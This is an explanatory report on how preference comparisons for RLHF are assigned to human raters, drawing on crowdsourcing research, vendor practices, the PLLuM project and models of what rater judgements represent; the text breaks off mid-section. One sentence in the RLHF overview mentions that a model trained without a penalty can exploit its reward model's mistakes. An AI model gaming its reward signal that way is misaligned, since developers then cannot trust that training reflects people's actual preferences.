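# Assigning preference comparisons to human raters by estimated quality

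## Preference comparisons, raters and two ways of handing out work

In a preference comparison, a person called a rater reads a prompt and two candidate responses and says which response is better. Developers of large language models collect tens of thousands or even millions of these judgements and train their models on them. Raters differ in what they know, how carefully they read and what they like, so it can matter who judges which comparison. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, or gathering work from many people over the internet, have worked on a similar allocation problem for well over a decade, often for tasks with a correct answer, such as checking a fact about a film.

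### From one judgement to a trained model

The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain it with a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response, from the model Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's response. Training uses the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the rater's reason, which may have been the right name, the caution or the fuller sentence.

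The developer then trains a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. It is often a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If A's reward is higher by 1, then e^−1 is about 0.37, and the chance that the rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. The chance is 50% if the rewards are equal and about 95% if A's is higher by 3. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward does not change the predictions.

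Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the collected labels most probable. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.73. These effects cancel if 27% of labels favour B, which is the share the model predicts at that gap. A rater who clicks at random favours B half the time, which pulls the gap towards zero. The formula doesn't include who gave each label, so it treats random labels the same as careful ones.

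In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because a model trained without this limit can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the labels shape the result with either method.

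Collectors have two common checks on those labels. A gold question is a task with an answer fixed in advance, which the collector mixes in to check the rater. A repeat label is another rater's label on the same comparison. HPDv3, the dataset of image preferences behind the scoring model *HPSv3* (2025), was collected using both. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and to join, raters had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Each pair in the main dataset then went to between 9 and 19 raters. The test keeps out almost everyone who guesses at random, since they would pass only about six times in a thousand, but its answer key is itself a matter of taste, and the artists' own judgements agreed only 80% of the time.

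### Pull, push and the arrangements between them

ul Hassan, O’Riain and Curry (2013), in *Effects of Expertise Assessment on the Quality of Task Routing*, distinguish two ways of getting tasks to people. Under pull assignment, people search or browse the tasks on offer and take the ones they want, usually first come, first served. Under push assignment, the system decides which person receives which task.

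To push tasks well, a system needs information about each worker. In a very simple form of push by estimated quality, ul Hassan and colleagues estimated workers' knowledge of each subject from self-ratings, test tasks or both. A worker who answered three of four test questions about gangster films correctly scored 0.75 on that subject. When a new question came in, the system ranked workers by their average score on the question's subjects.

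Most real arrangements fall between free choice and assignment. A platform can let people choose only among projects they have qualified for. It can recommend some tasks and let the person decide. Or it can keep a queue and give the next task to whoever is logged in.

A simple queue is a push system, since people do not pick their own tasks, but it needs no estimate of anyone's quality. Kaya Tasks' *Can I choose which tasks to do?*, a help page for people who draw outlines on images, describes a first-in-first-out queue with a skip button. The labelling software Encord lists tasks by priority and then by age, though managers can also assign them to particular people. In a queue of this kind, a careless rater and an excellent one who log in at the same moment have the same chance of getting the next comparison.

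The level at which raters are matched to work also matters. In *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) distinguish between matching workers to types of task and matching them to individual questions. The same distinction applies to preference work. A company can carefully choose the raters for a medical project, then hand out its comparisons in any order.

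### Who hands out preference work in 2025 and 2026

AI developers mostly leave recruitment to intermediaries. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The early papers are fairly open about how raters were hired. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Anthropic used Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and its screening principles were quite different from OpenAI's. Later documents disclose far less, and Chalkidis found nothing further on OpenAI's raters from GPT-4 onwards and nothing on hiring or screening for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

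Newer documents do not supply the missing details. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that it engages people through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and sets out principles on pay and workplace safety. The passage does not explain how the platforms screen people or who gets which comparison. For OpenAI, the best recent evidence comes from the press. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors who review ChatGPT prompts, and audit them for using AI to do the work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, credits the story to 404 Media.

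Teams that publish their data tend to say more about their raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA gathered about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Scale AI recruited and managed the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, handled those for prompts in languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts and experience as a software engineer for coding prompts. The choice of vendor may have affected the labels. Scale AI's raters mostly called one response clearly better, while Translated's tended to report little or no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, but also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

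Platforms' own help pages are the best source on how much choice a rater has. They describe how work is handed out, though they are partly advertising and cover many kinds of AI training work besides comparisons.

DataAnnotation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pull system limited to qualified people. The company adds workers to projects based on their expertise and qualification tests, and the workers choose among those projects. Good work gives them access to more projects, and poor work can end their access. Mindrift also qualifies people for each project, and it warns that others often claim new tasks soon after release, so those who read the email early reach a batch first. The work therefore goes to the qualified raters who respond fastest, and promptness may have little to do with judgement.

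Other companies push work at the project level. Handshake's projects are "not self-serve", and staff match people to them by qualifications, experience and profile. Alignerr's *How do I start working on a project after onboarding?* explains that the company assigns projects by availability and interview performance. The person then sees the pay rate and decides whether to accept.

Outlier, a commercial platform owned by Scale AI, is pursuing both approaches. *Your expertise, your choice* (2026) presents a marketplace where people pick from projects that match their verified skills, and claims that this choice improves the work. *Testing Other Features* (2026) describes trials of a queue that takes account of expertise, recent feedback on submissions and the kinds of work a person has done well, which is push by estimated quality or close to it. Outlier published neither the assignment rule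 nor any results with these announcements, so they show little more than that companies find the idea attractive.

Raters who are free to refuse work may still feel pressure to accept it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature, follows a woman under the pseudonym Katya who worked through the data company Mercor. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers cancelled her first project within days of her starting. The next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes between signing the contract and the introductory call. She took it because the first job had ended so suddenly. One case cannot show how common this is, but it is relevant to any collector who treats acceptance as a sign of interest or competence.

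Some comparisons come from users instead of assigned raters. ChatGPT occasionally shows its users two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know best what they were asking but have no particular incentive to compare the responses carefully. Gold questions do not suit this setting either, because the company does not control what users ask.

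The largest gap in this material is how comparisons are assigned to raters within a project. Handshake's raters sometimes work on its own platform and sometimes, as its *Using the Annotation Platform FAQs and Troubleshooting* explains, directly on the AI developer's, so either company may set the rule for assigning individual comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions that designers of preference training face: selecting raters, instructing them, validating their answers and combining those answers. It does not list deciding which rater should judge which comparison. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that few commercial crowdsourcing platforms had adopted the academic methods by 2021, so it is not safe to assume that companies use them without disclosing it.

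### PLLuM, a documented case

A consortium of six research institutions built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, with funding from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the consortium collected preferences, starting in September 2024. About 40% of the raters were the consortium's own researchers and trained specialists. The rest came through KODA.AI, a contractor the consortium chose by competitive tender.

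Seventy people applied for the external places. They rated model responses, corrected faulty ones, wrote better answers where the model had failed and justified their low ratings. The project chose among them by how consistent they were with gold-standard evaluations, how clearly they justified their ratings and how aware they were of the subject. Every rater, internal or external, then worked through 100 items with expert labels and received an individual report on their errors. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough to meet the project's threshold moved on to real work, and senior reviewers kept spot-checking them.

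For most of the data, a rater ranked four responses to the same prompt. Four ranked responses yield up to six comparisons, so one careless ranking can spoil six comparisons. A rater who found all four responses inadequate could add their own answer, which raised the maximum to ten. The 8,757 rankings produced 55,067 of the corpus's 57,374 preference pairs.

The remaining pairs came from scores, and for these pairs the assignment of raters could directly affect the label. The project gave the two responses in a pair to different raters and counted the response with the higher average score as preferred. If a strict rater scored the better response and a lenient rater scored the worse one, the worse response could be labeled as preferred.

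PLLuM's main assignment rule sent controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts only to raters at NASK, a national research institute, who had extra training in ethical annotation and safety auditing. External raters saw only neutral prompts, such as requests for a piece of writing or questions about public services. Kocoń and colleagues say the rule spared external raters distressing material, put difficult cases before people who knew the legal and social context, and kept the work in line with Responsible AI guidelines and the EU AI Act. Only the second reason concerns label quality. It is plausible, but their account of the corpus includes no trial in which both groups judged the same sensitive prompts. The rule also means that the roughly 10,000 controversial or sensitive examples in the corpus reflect the views of one institute's staff.

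The system assigned the work, but raters still had some choice in what they judged, and a good deal of choice in ranking tasks. They could discard up to 5% of prompts in scoring tasks and 40% in ranking tasks if the prompts were vague, needed knowledge they lacked or could not be checked with a reasonable search.

PLLuM thus pushed comparisons to raters according to the prompt's topic and the group's training. It also had each rater's results on 100 expert-labelled items, but the published procedure uses them only to decide who may start. Systems built by crowdsourcing researchers would keep using such a record to send each new item to the people most likely to judge it well. Judging well has a clear meaning when the item is a fact about a film, but it may not when raters compare two answers to a controversial question. Raters also have their own reasons to accept, skip or rush items. Both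 problems bear on whether estimated quality can decide who judges what.

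## What crowdsourcing studies found when systems chose the worker

A collector can use a record of each person's accuracy to decide how much weight to give their answers and which tasks to send them. Crowdsourcing researchers have worked on both problems, and their assignment methods build on the arithmetic of weighted votes.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

In the simplest model, every task has two possible answers, one of which is right. Each worker answers correctly with a probability p that is the same on every task, and workers make mistakes independently of one another.

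Suppose several workers vote on a task, and that answers A and B were equally likely before anyone voted. If A is right, everyone who voted for A was correct (probability p) and everyone who voted for B was wrong (probability 1 − p). If B is right, it is the other way round. Now divide the probability of these votes given A by their probability given B. Each vote for A contributes a factor of p/(1 − p), and each vote for B contributes (1 − p)/p. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

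log-odds of A = Σ log(p/(1 − p)) over votes for A − Σ log(p/(1 − p)) over votes for B

The best rule is a vote in which each worker has the weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the worker is correct. Answer A is more likely when the weights of the votes for A, minus the weights of the votes for the other answer, total more than zero. A worker who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other answer.

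Suppose three workers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote is right about 79% of the time, which is the sum of the cases where all three are right (32.4%), the best worker and exactly one other are right (43.2%), and only the two weaker workers are right (3.6%). The weights are 2.20 for the best worker and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six agreeing workers at 60% to outvote the best one. With only two, the weighted vote always follows the best worker and is right 90% of the time. The two weaker workers' labels cost money without improving the weighted vote, and they make the majority vote less accurate than the best worker alone.

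All this assumes that the collector knows each worker's p. If the collector mixed up the best worker with a weaker one, the weighted vote would match the weaker worker's answer and be right only 60% of the time, well below the simple majority's accuracy.

### Random assignment when workers never return

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how few labels a collector can buy and still get reliable answers when nobody knows the workers' accuracies. In their model, workers arrive one at a time, complete a batch of tasks and never return. This roughly described Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the crowd was large, anonymous and always changing.

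Their method makes every assignment in advance. The collector decides how many workers will see each task and how many tasks each worker will get, then pairs them at random within those limits. The method uses no gold questions. Once the answers are in, an algorithm alternates between two calculations. It scores each task by adding up the answers, coded as +1 or −1, with each multiplied by the worker's current reliability score. It then rescores each worker, raising the score for every answer that matches the current estimate and lowering it for every answer that doesn't. A worker's reliability score for a particular task leaves out their answer to that task, so the answer doesn't affect its own weight. After some rounds (20 in the simulations), the sign of each task's total gives its label. Researchers call this message passing, because scores go back and forth between tasks and workers.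 The older Dawid–Skene method similarly alternates between estimating answers and estimating workers' reliability.

The number of labels needed per task depends on the quality of the crowd, q, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all workers. A perfect worker contributes 1 to this average, a worker who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.64, one who is right 60% of the time contributes 0.04, and a guesser contributes nothing. For a target error rate ε, the number of labels per task grows in proportion to (1/q) log(1/ε), so halving q doubles it. With majority voting, it grows with 1/q² in the worst case, so halving q quadruples it. These formulas show how the number of labels grows, but they are a poor guide to how many to buy. Karger and colleagues prove their guarantee for (32/q) log(2/ε) labels per task, which is about 565 for a crowd with q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%.

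Message passing also needs enough overlap between workers. Below a certain number of labels per task and tasks per worker, it does no better than a majority vote. The team tested this by asking 28 Mechanical Turk workers the same 50 questions about which of two colours was closer to a third, then drawing smaller samples from their answers. Message passing overtook majority voting at about eight labels per task, where the theory had predicted about five. HPDv3 has at least nine raters per pair, which is above that level. If a collector buys only one label per comparison, there is no overlap between workers and the method cannot help.

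In the colour test, the worker picks one of two options, much as in a preference comparison. But the test has an answer key based on standard measurements of colour distance. The team put each of ten such questions to 210 people, and the majority agreed with the key every time.

Karger and colleagues also considered adaptive assignment, in which the system chooses each new batch based on earlier answers. They proved that, for the worst kind of crowd, even the best adaptive scheme needs a budget that grows in the same way as it does without adaptation, so it can save no more than a constant factor. They attributed this to workers never returning, which means the system can't give more work to someone it has found to be excellent. They concluded that a reliable reputation system would be essential to benefit fully from adaptive designs.

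Many preference collectors already have the rater records that model lacks. PLLuM, for example, had names and test results for all its raters. The theorem is therefore no argument for or against using such records to assign work. Karger and colleagues knew of several systems that first identified good workers and then reused them, but these had been tested only on stored datasets, by replaying old answers as if the system could choose whom to ask.

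### Buying more labels for harder tasks

The theorem also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Khetan and Oh (2016) dropped that assumption in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* and found that adaptive assignment then helps a good deal.

They describe each task by the share of perfect workers who would answer yes. A task is clear if the share is 100% or zero, and ambiguous if it is near 50%. Their measure of clarity is λ = (2 × share − 1)², which is 1 for a clear task, 0.25 for one that splits perfect workers 75 to 25, and 0.04 for one that splits them 60 to 40. The number of labels a task needs is proportional to 1/λ, so the 60–40 task needs 25 times as many as the clear one.

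Khetan and Oh's algorithm buys labels in rounds. It starts with a few labels for every task, runs message passing, and decides the answers for tasks whose totals are far from zero. The other tasks go through again, and each time the algorithm moves on to a harder group, it buys at least twice as many new labels per task. A final round decides whatever is left. Giving every task the same number of labels would mean buying enough for the hardest tasks and wasting most of the labels on the rest.

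In a simulation with 1,800 tasks at three levels of difficulty, 30% of the simulated workers were perfect and the rest guessed. The algorithm needed about 180 labels per task to reduce errors to 0.2%, while the version that gave every task the same number of labels needed 360. The algorithm must be given the distribution of task difficulty and the crowd's average reliability in advance, and the proof assumes that the average difficulty of the tasks still open is known exactly.

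The algorithm chooses which tasks get more labels but not which workers provide them, so it belongs to the economics of repeat labels as much as to assignment. Khetan and Oh also define the right answer as the one most of the crowd would give, which is awkward for preferences. If careful raters split 60 to 40 on a comparison, the algorithm buys many labels to find out which side has the majority, then records only the winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the discarded split is the useful result because it implies a reward gap of about 0.4. The algorithm would spend most of its budget on contested comparisons like this one.

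### Matching workers to types of task

The model in *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification* (Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan, 2013) allows a worker's accuracy to vary with the type of task. Someone who knows little about dogs will struggle to tell a Welsh terrier from an Airedale, but may be good at other tasks. The system is given the type of every task and gold questions for each type.

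Each arriving worker states how many tasks they are willing to do and answers gold questions of every type. The share they get right on each type is the system's estimate of their accuracy on that type. To estimate how scarce good labels are for each task, the system also hires an extra group of workers at the start and treats them as a sample of those still to come. It uses their estimated accuracies to compute a weight for each task, which is high if few people can do the task well.

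When a later worker arrives, the value of giving them a task is (2p − 1)² times the task's weight, minus 1 for the price of the label. The worker gets every task whose value is at least zero, or only the most valuable ones if there are too many. A terrier expert who is also good at easy tasks will therefore tend to get the terriers.

Ho and colleagues weight each answer by 2p − 1 instead of the log-odds, so a worker who is right 90% of the time counts for four times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. This makes it easy to guarantee a limit on the error rate. Each label contributes (2p − 1)² to its task, and the error rate is at most ε once the contributions add up to 2 ln(1/ε). For a 5% error rate the total must reach about 6, which takes ten workers at 90% or 150 at 60%. The rule is very cautious, because a simple majority of three workers at 90% is already right 97% of the time.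 But since the contributions add up, finding the cheapest assignment becomes a standard optimisation problem.

Ho and colleagues' simulations used too few gold questions to estimate each worker's accuracy precisely. Each worker answered only 10 or 20 per task type, but by their formula, estimating a worker's accuracy on one type to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185. With 20 questions, about 6% of workers who guess will get 14 or more right, and so appear to be at least 70% accurate.

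The simulations used 1,000 tasks and 300 workers, plus 90 more workers for the initial sample. At 20 gold questions each, testing them took 7,800 labels, or nearly eight for every real task. The comparison with Karger and colleagues' random assignment included these labels. When half the workers guessed and the other half were right 70% of the time, Ho and colleagues' method made fewer errors for the same number of labels. When all workers were 64% accurate, it did worse, because there were no better workers to find and testing still used up labels. In a further simulation, each worker was good at one type of task and guessed on the others. As the number of types rose from one to three, the results got worse quickly with random assignment and much more slowly with matching.

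Testing raters in order to match them to tasks is worthwhile only if they differ enough, and a preference collector can check that with a pilot before building the system. NVIDIA required raters of scientific prompts to have a relevant degree, which also matches people by type but uses credentials instead of gold questions. This is cheaper, but a degree is weaker evidence of how well someone judges answers.

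### Choosing questions for a worker who has asked for work

All three of these methods rely mainly on proofs and simulations. *QASCA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested its method on live Mechanical Turk workers. Workers chose whether to accept a job (pull assignment), and the system chose which questions the job contained (push assignment).

QASCA keeps a running probability for each possible answer to every question. When a worker asks for work, it looks at the questions that worker has not yet seen. For each one, it predicts the worker's answer with a random draw based on the running probabilities and the worker's estimated accuracy, then updates the probabilities as if the worker had given that answer. It measures the benefit of asking as the change in the probability of the leading answer, and assigns the worker the questions with the largest benefits.

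A worker who is right 75% of the time might be assigned a question whose leading answer has an 80% probability of being correct. If the system predicts that the worker will support that answer, its probability rises to (0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 92%, a benefit of 12 points. On a question with two answers at 50% each, either choice raises the chosen answer to 75%, a benefit of 25 points, so the system assigns the undecided question first.

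For two-answer questions, this order hardly depends on who the worker is. If the system describes each worker by a single accuracy figure, the least certain questions come first for a worker at 95% and for one at 60%, apart from random variation. The worker's identity matters more if the system keeps finer records, such as how often someone labels a neutral tweet as positive. Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of record on their five applications. The finer records clearly helped on two, raising the score from 79% to 87% on the sentiment of tweets and from 73% to 82% on matching product descriptions, but made little difference on the other three.

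The live test compared QASCA with five other systems, including one that assigned questions at random. Each job paid a worker 12 cents for 24 questions, four chosen by each system, in mixed order. All six systems therefore had the same workers at the same time, which makes this the best-controlled comparison of the four algorithms. Each application had 1,000 or 2,000 questions and between 97 and 193 workers, and each question got three answers on average. QASCA's results were more than 8% better than the other systems'.

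Some of the improvement possible in such tests comes from how the final answers are chosen rather than from assignment. Three of the applications used the F-score, a measure that balances finding all the items of one kind against including wrong ones. Reporting the most probable answer does not always give the best F-score. When Zheng and colleagues applied their rule for choosing final answers to the other five systems, those systems' scores on the three applications rose by between 1% and 14% on average, with no new labels. It therefore makes sense for collectors who want better labels to look at how they combine answers before they change who gives them. The test does not address whether workers should choose their own questions, since none of the six systems let them.

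### Push against pull

In *Pick-A-Crowd*, Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2013) compared assigning tasks to workers with letting workers choose their own. They recruited more than 170 Mechanical Turk workers to use a Facebook application and recorded which pages each had liked. The test had 320 questions on seven topics, and most asked the worker to identify a picture by choosing from five answers.

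Under pull assignment, the questions went to the first three or five Mechanical Turk workers to take them. Under push assignment, the system ranked the people in the application and used the top three or five. A majority vote decided the answer in both cases. The best ranking method searched the pages people had liked for the words in the task description, and counted each page it found as a vote for the people who liked it.

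Difallah and colleagues also tried Amazon's "Masters", workers the platform gives a special status for their past performance. They had to pay $1.00 per task instead of $0.25 to get enough Masters. The table shows the share of questions each group got right.

| Topic | Pull, first three workers | Pull, three Masters | Best push method, five workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
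| Actors | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Music | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Book authors | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Films | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Anime | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Cricket | 0.004 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The average rose from 0.66 to 0.85, but cricket accounts for more than half of the difference. The first workers to take the cricket questions knew almost nothing about the game, and one of them said so in a comment. Without cricket, the averages are 0.77 and 0.87. The best push method also did worse than pull on anime and no better on films.

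The 0.85 figure is also the best result from ten push variants. They averaged 0.75, and the weakest only matched the 0.66 that pull achieved. The 0.85 result used five answers per question, while the best pull result used three. With three answers, the same push method scored 0.80. Push assignment probably did help in this test, but by less than the gap between 0.85 and 0.66 suggests.

The system matched people by their interests rather than their past reliability. People who had liked more than about 30 relevant pages tended to do well, but having fewer likes predicted very little, and some people with few relevant likes were very accurate. The Masters group, the closest thing to selection by past quality, did worse on average than ordinary workers. Its results ranged from 0.90 on actors to 0.10 on soccer and anime. This is weak evidence, with three workers per question, but it suggests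 that a good general reputation may be a poor predictor of accuracy on a particular topic.

The people the system chose clicked on 57% of the notifications it sent. At that rate, a system has to contact about nine people to get five. Difallah and colleagues expected push assignment to take longer than pull for reasons like this, but they do not report completion times.

All the questions had right answers, so workers only needed to know the subject. If the task were to choose the better of two cricket match reports, a system that selected cricket fans would collect judgments that reflected their tastes as well as their knowledge.

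### The assumptions behind the results

It is hard to rank these methods against one another. Slivkins and Vaughan (2013), in *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets*, pointed out that most theoretical papers on crowdsourcing propose a model of their own, which leaves it unclear which features matter most. The results do share a number of assumptions, though, and a preference collector can check them one by one:

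- Each task has one right answer, or at least one that most of the crowd would give. Without it, the accuracy p has no clear meaning, and a careful rater with unusual tastes gets the same low score as a careless one. Even Crowd-BT, an algorithm designed for comparisons, assumes a single ranking that everyone perceives with more or less noise.
- Workers make their mistakes independently. If raters share a weakness for confident prose, their agreement will make a vote look more certain than it is.
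- The average worker does better than chance. Karger and colleagues note that if most workers were wrong, the same answers would fit the opposite labels equally well, and no algorithm could tell the two cases apart.
- A worker is equally accurate on every task, or on every task of a known type. A single comparison can involve medical facts, tone and length all at once, and it is not obvious what its type should be.
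- The system can estimate accuracy well enough, from gold questions or from overlapping answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that if the estimates are unreliable, the assignments that depend on them will not improve quality as intended.
- The care people take does not depend on the assignment rule or the pay. All four algorithms treat accuracy as a fixed trait, and their tests put the same price on every label. Slivkins and Vaughan call incentives perhaps the hardest and most controversial part of the problem to model.
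- People do the tasks the system gives them. A rater who can skip, discard or ignore work still has a say in who judges what, as PLLuM's raters did.

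## Deciding what a rater's answer is meant to represent

Anyone who wants to assign comparisons to raters by accuracy first has to decide what makes an answer right, and that depends on why they are asking raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three reasons: raters can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence about something the designers do not know, or exercise authority on behalf of a population.

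### Extension, evidence and authority

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Suppose a company wants its model to use numbered lists only for steps that must happen in order. Anyone who can learn this rule is eligible to apply it. A bad answer is one the designers would overrule, so a rater who prefers numbered lists everywhere gives bad answers, even if the preference is sincere. Designers can write the gold questions themselves, and a rater's accuracy is the chance of giving the designers' answer. Assigning work by quality makes sense here, and the crowdsourcing results apply with little change.

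Under the evidence model, raters tell the designers something new. If two responses give different doses of a medicine, one of them may be wrong regardless of what the company thinks. Eligible raters are people with the relevant knowledge, and a bad answer is a false one, even if the designers believe it too. The case for assigning comparisons by raters' accuracy is strongest under this model. But agreement with the designers is a poor measure of accuracy unless they have checked their answer key against a reliable source.

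Raters' answers can also be evidence of public opinion, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. The wording of the question then determines who is a good rater. If the question is "Do you find this offensive?", the collector needs a representative sample, and only careless or dishonest answers are bad. Removing people with unusual reactions would bias the estimate. An answer to "Would most people find this offensive?" is a prediction, which the collector could check against a survey. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at detecting community standards, and sending them more questions of this second kind would be reasonable.

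Under the authority model, raters decide a question themselves rather than inform the people who will decide it. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the election question has a factual answer, but a refusal raises a question of democratic legitimacy. The raters act as a "mini-legislature", whose answers count because the group represents the population, so they should be a random or representative sample. The collector can reject an answer because the rater did not read the responses, but not because it is unpopular. Sending more of these comparisons to raters with high scores would in effect give those raters extra votes.

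One objection is that the raters have no independent authority, because the designers hire them, write the questions and combine the answers. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them make their own decisions. That shows such an arrangement is possible, but it only works if the company commits in advance to accepting results it dislikes. A contractor whom the company can drop at short notice is also much less independent than a regulator.

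Extension and authority are hard to combine, because a company that screens a panel for agreement with its designers removes the independence that gave the panel its standing. Coyne also warns that a company might advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, and so appear to share responsibility for harm that is really its own.

### Splitting one comparison into several questions

A single comparison can involve all three roles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One response warns of depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour, and another tells the user to relax and get enough sleep. The better response depends on how the rater ranks three principles: being accurate, referring people to experts and reducing anxiety. If the collector sends this comparison to a doctor for accuracy,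 the label will also reflect the doctor's view of how much to worry a patient.

Coyne recommends asking about each quality of a response separately and choosing the model that suits it. Clinicians could judge which response is medically accurate, trained raters could check the formatting, and a representative panel could decide how cautious the advice should be. The collector could then test raters differently for each question, and test the panel only for attention.

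*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some evidence that raters answer more consistently when questions are separated. Raters ranked the same responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness. When they were asked for one overall preference instead, agreement was 61.7%, and the share of labels the researchers approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%. This supports splitting the question, but not assigning the parts to different people, because the same crowd answered both. Higher agreement also does not prove that the answers were better, since raters may just have found it easier to apply the same narrow definition.

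Separate labels still have to be combined for training, and *Safe RLHF* shows that a developer can do this after collecting them. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a separate "cost model" on the harmfulness labels. Training then raised the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. A multiplier on the cost rose when the model was too harmful and fell when it was safe enough. The team also tried subtracting the cost from the reward at seven fixed weights, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

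The developer still has to choose the limit. When raters give an overall preference, they decide case by case how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and splitting the question takes that decision away from them. Coyne answers that a single reward already contains some hidden weighting, and that developers can also ask whether the weighting should come from designers, evidence or a representative body. A collector could keep a small set of overall comparisons, judged by whoever ought to decide the trade-off, and use it to set the weights. Separate questions also require more labels, so they are most worthwhile where the parts need different raters.

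### What OpenAI, Anthropic and later projects chose

OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and stated which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers chose raters by their overall impression of each candidate, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking.

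Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This change is coherent under the extension model, in which the right answer changes when the designers change their minds.

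It is less clear how much the screening achieved. The raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time and also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. But both groups came from the same vendors, so these results are little evidence of what the wider public would have preferred.

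In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly did not filter raters by agreement. They let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well, so they checked samples of the raters' writing. They banned only a small number of people for very poor work. They later measured agreement between raters and researchers, which averaged about 63%. If the two companies' comparisons were equally hard, Anthropic's average rater would have fallen below OpenAI's cutoff.

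Coyne classifies Anthropic's approach as evidence because it relied on raters' independent judgement. Bai and colleagues hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But when they reviewed their raters, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Selecting the best writers from such a small group may have found good judges, but it could not produce a representative sample.

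Later projects that describe their screening often follow OpenAI. PLLuM tested raters against experts, and HPDv3 tested them against artists. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements, used 70 full-time raters who had passed a test before signing a contract. Inspectors checked their work against the research team's standards and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to about 90%. Some of the sharpest disagreements were about how an assistant should handle marijuana legalisation and gun control, which the team blamed on overly simple criteria. Clearer criteria may well have helped. But on gun control, 90% agreement with a research team is a success only if the raters' job is to apply that team's judgement to more examples.

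The authority model is more common in research proposals. Coyne's example is jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022), which models each rater separately and lets the developer choose which people decide a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

### How the choice of raters changes the reward

Selection affects training through the shares of raters who prefer each response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that fits a given split is:

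r(A) − r(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

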